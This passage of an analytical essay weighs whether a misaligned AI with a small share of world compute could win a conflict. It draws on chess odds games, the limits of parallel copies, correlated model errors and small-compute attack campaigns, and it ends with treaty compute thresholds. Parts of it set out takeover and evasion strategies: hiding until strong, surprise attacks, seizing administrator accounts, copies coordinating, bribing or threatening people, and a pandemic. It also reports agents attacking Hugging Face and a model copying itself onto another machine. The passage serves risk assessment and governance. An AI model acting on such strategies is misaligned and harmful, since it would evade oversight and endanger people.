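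Without its queen, Stockfish won only 1 of 10 games against titotal. Without two bishops, it won 2 of 4. Without a rook, it won or drew about 50 games before titotal beat it. By the usual point values, titotal started with 30% more material than the engine in the queen games, 18% more in the bishop games and about 15% more in the rook games. A resource counts only if its owner can use it, and the extra rook helped least because a rook starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game, by which time Stockfish had usually won material back.

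Several commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that the results understate what a skilled player can do with fewer pieces. Stockfish chooses moves as though its opponent will answer perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that a beginner would fall into. A reviewer quoted in a later copy of the thread considered the main result "severely undermined" once developers had built engines designed for playing with missing pieces.

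The engine project Leela Chess Zero now has versions trained to beat strong humans from such positions. At a tournament reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), one version played without a rook against players with an average rating of 2,166, far stronger than titotal. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

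In another challenge, an engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. It scored over 86% in about 300 fast games against strong players, most of them International Masters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in slightly slower games, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, had a winning record, 20 to 14. Online results may overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. The Jerusalem games had prize money and controls against cheating, so they are better evidence.

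The Jerusalem tournament also gives a rough measure of how much longer thinking helps. At rook odds, humans played about 600 Elo points better in long games than in fast ones. A 60-move game allows about 120 minutes at the slow setting and 5 at the fast one, a 24-fold difference. The gain is therefore about 130 points for each doubling of thinking time, close to the figure for search in Hex. However, human thinking time is not equivalent to chip time, and the fast games involved different players.

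When one side has more compute, both sides can learn to play to their strengths. KataGo, an engine for the board game Go, sometimes trains with one side allowed up to eight times as much search as the other. KataGo's developer says the side with more search learns to create complicated positions in which its opponent will make mistakes, and the side with less learns to keep things simple. Titotal beat Stockfish by trading as many pieces as possible. A developer facing a cleverer AI might similarly simplify the situation by stopping every computing job and restarting only those its staff understand.

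### Why copies can add less than soldiers

A second soldier can hold another stretch of trench, but a second copy of an AI may have nothing useful to do. Suppose 5% of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, and the rest divides perfectly. The gain in speed from *n* workers is

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ *n*)**

Suppose 5% of a project's work must be done in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among copies of an AI. The project finishes about 17 times as fast with 100 copies as with one, and about 20 times as fast with 9,900. A side with 99 times as many copies is only 19% faster. The 5% is invented, but any project with an unavoidable sequence of steps has a limit on how much extra copies can speed it up.

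Dividing work among agents can even make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. Both had the same total compute, so the experiment measured the effect of splitting compute rather than adding more. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than one agent.

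Teams of agents lose efficiency partly because they have to communicate. A single agent remembers everything it has done, while team members have to summarise their work for each other and lose details. The number of possible links between agents also grows quickly, from 45 among ten agents to almost 500,000 among a thousand. A coordinator reduces the number of links and can catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that unconnected agents multiplied errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator. They also found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks.

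Larger groups of animals usually win fights, but *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* describes an exception among vervet monkeys. Bigger troops spread out over more ground, and troops that were more spread out won less often.

Copies of an AI also share their mistakes, which is a more serious problem for a large force of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. If one copy's estimate was far too high, the others' usually were too. This shared error made up a median of 90.6% of the total variance, which limits how many independent opinions a group is worth:

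**independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.906)**

Thirty copies count as 1.1 independent opinions, and so do a million. Three rounds of debate made the copies agree far more but left their shared error almost unchanged. The models were small by current standards, but bigger models may have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer.

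A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that models from the same family can also outvote a better model. It tested 17 models, five of them from one family, on questions about pictures. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but most of the others were wrong.

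Voting works when different attempts make different mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which sampling many answers from one model and taking the most common one raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The gain shrinks as models improve.

More copies help most when someone can check the answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so using a perfect checker to select among their answers could have beaten every individual model by a wide margin. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test whether a break-in has worked. If each attempt at such a task has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will. But if the model's weights leave every copy unable to find the solution, more attempts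 won't help.

Running many copies should therefore help an AI more with hacking than with judging how a government will respond to it. There is no quick way to test that judgement, and all the copies may make the same mistake.

### Why copies can add more

Armies put much of their effort into keeping soldiers on the same side, by paying and supplying them and punishing deserters. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if the weights lead one copy to pursue some goal, the others may pursue it too without pay or threats. An AI could then share a plan with a thousand copies at less risk of betrayal than a human conspirator would face in telling three people.

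Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because each reacts to its own instructions and what it has seen. About two-fifths of the OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, although most were copies of the same model. A goal that depends on each copy's task will also hold a group together less well than one built into the weights.

Copies can also share what they learn very quickly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists fast communication and running many instances in parallel as two ways an AI could surpass humans. If one copy discovers a weakness in a widely used program, it can send the working attack to every other copy in seconds, whereas an army that discovers a better tactic has to retrain its soldiers. With enough compute, an AI could also train new weights on the experience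 of thousands of copies, which all of them could then load.

By sharing discoveries, a large group of AI copies can achieve more than the same number of copies working separately. Suppose each of 1,000 copies makes one useful discovery a day and shares it with the rest. After a day, every copy can use 1,000 discoveries, whereas a copy working alone has one. In practice many of the discoveries would be duplicates, because the copies think alike, which also leads them to make the same mistakes.

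Defenders can also exploit the similarity between a misaligned AI's copies. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and a developer who captures a copy can study it and test traps on it thousands of times. Defenders can also run many copies of a model they trust and let them share discoveries, so much of the benefit of sharing goes to whichever side has more chips.

### Surprise and secrecy

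Every ratio so far assumes that both sides know they are in a conflict. Early on, a misaligned AI may be the only side that knows. If it controls 1% of the world's compute and its opponents use 2% to look for it, it is outnumbered 2 to 1 rather than 99 to 1, because the other 97% is still used for ordinary work such as answering customers' questions and choosing advertisements. It would then need a quality edge of 2 under the linear law or 4 under the square law.

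Surprise also undermines the strategy-stealing assumption. The majority cannot copy a surprise attack against an opponent it does not know about.

Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa shows how much surprise can offset a disadvantage in numbers. In November 1532, Pizarro had 168 men in Cajamarca, and Atahualpa was camped nearby with an army of tens of thousands. Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards with several thousand attendants, most of them without weapons of war. The Spaniards attacked from hiding, killed many of the attendants and took him alive. To match an army of 40,000, each Spaniard would have had to be 238 times as effective as an Inca soldier under the linear law and about 57,000 times as effective under the square law. Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage, but nowhere near 57,000 to one, and they did not need one that large because most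 of the army never fought. Atahualpa continued to give orders as a prisoner, and his generals did not attack.

The rest of the conquest was much less lopsided. It took decades, and the Spaniards relied on thousands of local allies in an empire already weakened by civil war and probably by smallpox.

An AI could gain far more from capturing an administrator's account than from fighting for each machine. A fast AI could also surprise people because, unlike a chess player, it wouldn't have to wait its turn and could take many actions before they had responded to the first. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

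An AI that is hiding, though, has to either attack before it is as strong as it would like or keep growing and risk discovery. Once its opponents know about it, they can move chips from other work to the search within hours, and an AI that could have won at 2 to 1 may soon face odds closer to 99 to 1.

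## How much can be done with very little compute

An AI could do some kinds of serious harm with practically none of the world's compute. Ten old Nvidia V100s, which together count as about one H100e, would be enough for every attack campaign that a RAND researcher simulated in a January 2026 paper. One H100e is 0.000006% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network at a typical cost of $168. Better software also makes the same chips more useful every year. One researcher argues that a future kind of AI might match a person on a single chip.

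### Attack campaigns on ten old chips

Most rules about AI compute apply to large models or large clusters of chips. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates what an attacker could do without a large model or a large cluster. The campaigns it covers include disinformation, email fraud, fraud with cloned voices and sexual extortion.

Puri based each estimate on a documented past campaign, working out how many messages, images or recordings it involved and how long it lasted. He then measured how much computation small AI models needed to produce each kind of item on a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and added up the results. Some details were uncertain, such as the length of a typical post, so he repeated the calculation many times with different values and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

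A single V100 or Apple desktop computer could cover a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign and cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H100 performs 990 trillion, so ten V100s equal about 1.3 H100e. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, they equal about 0.6 H100e, because the V100 has no faster 8-bit mode.

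The totals are small because the original campaigns were small. One campaign that Puri used, from around the time of the Brexit referendum, had roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens. One H100e could write that many in about two hours at the middle-case output used earlier for OpenAI's fleet.

Puri measured what it takes to produce the material, not whether the campaign would work. All the simulated models had fewer than 30 billion weights, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of that size can carry out such campaigns successfully. The evidence so far covers separate parts of the job. In one experiment he cites, models with as few as 7 billion weights were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people shown fake faces from a much smaller model recognised them as fake only about 60% of the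 time.

Small models are improving quickly, however. Using test results for more than 5,000 freely downloadable models, Puri found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the real improvement may be smaller. But Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself onto another machine in a third of Palisade's runs, is also below the 30-billion-parameter limit.

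### A hardened network for $168

Breaking into a well-defended company takes more skill than writing fake posts, but it may not take many more chips. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The models began with a network connection but no login details, and had to get administrator control of the company's research systems without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

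| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty.

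At $2.50 per chip-hour, $168 pays for 67 chip-hours, or about 4 H100e running for 15.4 hours. That many chips is 0.00003% of the end-2025 stock. The true number of chips is probably lower, because OpenAI's prices cover more than chips. The $600,000 of usage that thieves took from METR would have paid for about 3,600 such runs.

An AI would need more than 4 H100e to run a model like this on its own hardware, since the weights have to fit in memory. But one machine can run many sessions. If GPT-6.2 Astra ran as Kimi K3 did in imec's test, an AI could attack 16 networks at once with a 20-H100e machine, and more than 100,000 with 1% of the end-2025 stock. Extra chips would let it attack more targets, though perhaps not harder ones.

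The conditions of the test favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what a customer could do with them.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alarms.
- An error in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
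- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small and had no real users, cloud services or old, neglected systems. Real networks might be easier to enter in some places and harder in others.

The missing safeguards matter less for a misaligned AI than for a criminal with an OpenAI account, because an AI running its own weights on its own chips could run without any safeguards its developer applies from outside. The lack of defenders matters more, because an AI can lose its access, and perhaps its chips, if somebody notices it.

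Such abilities may also spread to models that anyone can download. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking, and the gap later narrowed. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, they would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level between May and September 2027. AISI cautions that its finding may not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in ability, which began with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

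### What a fixed holding is worth after two years

Software progress lets developers get the same ability from less compute. They find better training methods, choose better data, and train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 40% fewer weights and took 3% of the compute to train. An AI that had its own weights could distill itself into a smaller model, though that model might not share all its goals.

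Researchers disagree about how fast training is getting more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a gain of 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2- and 50-fold. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average across several levels of ability, although the median level gives 16-fold.

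The estimates vary so much partly because data are scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes models of similar ability, picks out those that used less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through as few as three, so one unusual model can change the slope a great deal. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they used.

A misaligned AI with a few stolen machines would mostly run copies of itself, so the compute needed to run a model may matter more to it than the compute needed to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and the rest, about 3-fold a year, comes from better software.

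Small holdings may also gain less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, today's standard model design, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubles only about every 13 months. An H100 can do a run of that size in 17 minutes. A useful small cluster could do much larger runs, so its efficiency probably grows faster.

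If software improves by a factor *s* each year, then

**effective H100e after *t* years = H100e × *s*ᵗ**

The table applies this to the 20-H100e machine that could run one copy of Kimi K3's weights.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | 20 H100e after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | very small training runs | 1.9-fold | 72 |
| *The Price of Progress* | running a model | 3-fold | 180 |
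| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | training | 2- to 6-fold | 80–720 |
| Epoch AI | training | 10-fold | 2,000 |
| MIRI, median | training | 16-fold | 5,120 |
| MIRI, weighted average | training | 60-fold | 72,000 |

At Epoch AI's rate, an AI that kept 1% of the world's end-2025 compute for two years would then have as much effective training compute as the whole world had at the start.

It would still have fallen behind, because everyone else's software would have improved too and their chips would have multiplied. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed 1% shrinks to 0.16% in two years. Software changes that only if the AI improves faster than its rivals:

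**relative holding after *t* years = starting share × (own software gain ÷ rivals' software gain)ᵗ ÷ *g*ᵗ**

Here *g* is the factor by which the world's stock of compute grows each year. If *g* is 2.5, an AI with a fixed set of chips needs a yearly software gain 2.5 times as large as everyone else's just to keep its relative position. If its rivals' software improves 3-fold a year, its own must improve 7.5-fold.

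The AI would also have to keep its methods secret, since rivals could otherwise run them on far more chips. Secrecy would be easier for an AI than for a company, whose researchers change jobs and publish papers, but finding the methods would be harder. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review that found the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. An AI with 20 H100e could run few such experiments, though it could read published research and perhaps steal unpublished work.

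Some tasks, unlike contests with rivals, stay equally hard whatever anyone else does. Writing 100,000 fake posts takes the same amount of text in 2028 as in 2026, and a company that never updates its network doesn't become harder to break into. An AI with a shrinking share of world compute can still become more dangerous each year at tasks like these.

Training may also eventually become possible on very little hardware. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if efficiency keeps improving, limits on compute will probably stop working at some point, for example when one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

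Training a leading model may take as many as 100,000 H100 chips. A mid-range graphics card has a tenth of an H100's speed, so training would have to become roughly a million times more efficient for one card to replace them. That would take almost 13 years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, six years at 10-fold and a little over three at 60-fold. Faster cards would shorten the wait, but it could be much longer if small training runs gain less than large ones. The resulting model would be like today's best, which may or may not be dangerous enough to matter.

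### Byrnes's one chip per human equivalent

These rates describe improvements to today's kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, discusses a more sudden change that AI safety writers often imagined ten or twenty years ago, in which a small team using very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes calls this a "brain in a box in a basement", and thinks something like it could become possible with a future type of AI that learns more like the brain does. Such an AI might need one chip or less for each human equivalent, including the compute to keep learning as it works.

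Byrnes's earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* explains why so little hardware might be enough. It starts with Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power and adjusts them downwards. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is almost exactly an H100's 16-bit speed. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, but Byrnes estimates that they store no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming card. He concludes that such a card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed, though he lists reasons he might be wrong.

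Byrnes's AI, at one chip per human equivalent, would improve on current AI because it could learn a new job, as a person can. In the middle case for OpenAI's fleet, each H100e already did the work of 25 people, but that count covers only tasks that current AI can do. In the formula for working capacity, Byrnes's AI would raise the quality of each copy without increasing the number of copies per chip.

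If he is right, an AI with 1,000 H100e, or 0.006% of the end-2025 stock, could have a staff of 1,000 tireless researchers, engineers and negotiators. If they were far more capable than any human, it would matter little whether the AI had 1,000 chips or 100,000. Lanchester's ratios would give an AI with 1,000 chips no real chance of winning, but they would apply only if it fought everyone else openly and at once. Governments watching the largest data centres might get no warning, since the team could have built the AI without using such a data centre.

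Compute share would matter again once others had the same software, because the rest of the world's chips could then run almost 16 million human equivalents against the AI's thousand. Under Byrnes's argument, share is nearly irrelevant only while the AI alone has the new method, or if it uses that time to gain a lasting advantage.

One objection is that new methods rarely work so well at small scale. If the largest advances have needed large experiments, a small team with little compute is unlikely to find the next one. The brain is some evidence against this objection, because it can learn to do science on about 20 watts. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and nobody yet knows how to copy the way it learns.

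Another objection is that a takeover would not follow quickly even if the one-chip premise is true. A superintelligent AI would learn faster than people, but it could not know the results of experiments that nobody had done. It might have to experiment in the real world for a year or more before it could replace human industry with new technology. Until then it would depend on power stations, chip factories and transport run by people. If it destroyed society too early, the electricity grid could fail within days or weeks, and most of its chips would stop.

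Defenders of the argument answer that people would do the physical work. An AI that had stolen or earned a great deal of money could hire them, and it could bribe, deceive or threaten others. A pandemic might kill most of humanity without the AI having to build any new industry. It might then need only a few chips, some solar panels and robots good enough to build more robots from salvaged parts.

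In one exchange, a critic who had stressed the importance of the electricity grid agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though very slowly. The two sides still disagreed about how long an AI would need human help before it could act alone. If it needs help for months or years, people have that long to notice it and react. They also have more reason to guard the AI inside large developers, because copies elsewhere could do little during that time.

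### What chips cannot supply

Many plans need something that an AI can't get by computing. Suppose a project needs 50 laboratory experiments, each of which takes a week and depends on the last. Those experiments will take almost a year whether the AI has 20 chips or 2 million. More chips can help the AI choose better experiments, and perhaps fewer of them, but they don't speed up an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

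Puri gives biological weapons as an example. An AI might describe a dangerous virus using very little compute, but someone would still need access to a laboratory to make it. He suggests that governments identify and protect the materials and data that the most harmful attacks require. Guarding a laboratory can stop a plan that no limit on chips would affect, although an AI could recruit someone who already has a key.

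Defenders face the same kind of limits, which can cancel their advantage in compute. A government with a million times as many chips as an attacker might design a vaccine in a day, but testing it, manufacturing it and delivering it to everyone would take far longer, and the attacker's work might be easier to finish. Defenders can benefit more from extra chips in computer security, because an AI can find a flaw, write a fix and test it inside a data centre, although somebody still has to install the fix.

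The scale of some harms depends on compute. Puri names mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where each extra person watched or drone steered requires more processing. Compute share is a better guide to an AI's capacity for these harms than to its capacity for a single break-in. But drones also have to be built in factories, and surveillance requires cameras or access to people's messages.

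### Where treaties would draw the line

Proposed limits on unmonitored chips show how little compute some people consider dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal that governments move every cluster with more than 16 H100e into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limit and notes that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It describes 16 as twice the number the book considers clearly safe, so the book's limit is eight.

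An American executive order of 2023 set a much higher threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast connections between their chips. That speed is equivalent to about 50,000 H100e for 8-bit operations or 100,000 for 16-bit operations. A later order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

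| Rule | Largest cluster it leaves alone | Share of 16 million | Belief about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 50,000–100,000 H100e | 0.3–0.6% | It comes from training the very largest models |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 16 H100e | 0.0001% | A few servers might train something dangerous as methods improve |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 8 H100e | 0.00005% | The same, with a wider margin of safety |

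The executive order treated compute as a fairly good measure of danger. Anyone who accepts MIRI's limit has to doubt that compute share is much of a guide to danger, since under that limit even one millionth of the world's chips is too many to leave unmonitored. But MIRI considered more than danger. Its *Summary* (2026) explains that the limits should also exclude most household and personal use. It puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100e are equivalent to 48 to 160 home computers.

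The gap between eight and 16 H100e amounts to a few months of software progress. If software improves 3-fold a year, eight H100e can do what 16 did about eight months earlier. At 10-fold a year, the gap is less than four months. The draft treaty calls 16 "likely still safe for some time yet" and would let the head of a new international agency lower the limit at once in an emergency, subject to a vote within 30 days.

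MIRI's draft also bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s at full 16-bit speed would take two years to perform that many, so it would be hard to break the ban with an unmonitored cluster. But if training became 10 times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

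It also restricts research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, which would matter if Byrnes is right. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. An AI that learned as efficiently as a brain could therefore reach an adult's level without exceeding the training limit, and a limit on chips that exempted home computers would not reliably prevent this.

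Sixteen H100e would also be enough to run some large existing models. Sixteen H200s count as 16 H100e and have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3's weights. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, which is slightly too little. Barnett's plan would let people keep running existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a dangerous one, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. On this view, governments have to act before anyone trains such a model.

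None of these limits would affect the ten V100s in Puri's study. To catch them, a treaty would have to cover any group of chips larger than about one H100e, which could be as few as three to ten home computers. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes and transcribing recorded calls, and found that each job he examined needed more compute than any of the attack campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the attackers would therefore stop many laboratories and businesses too.
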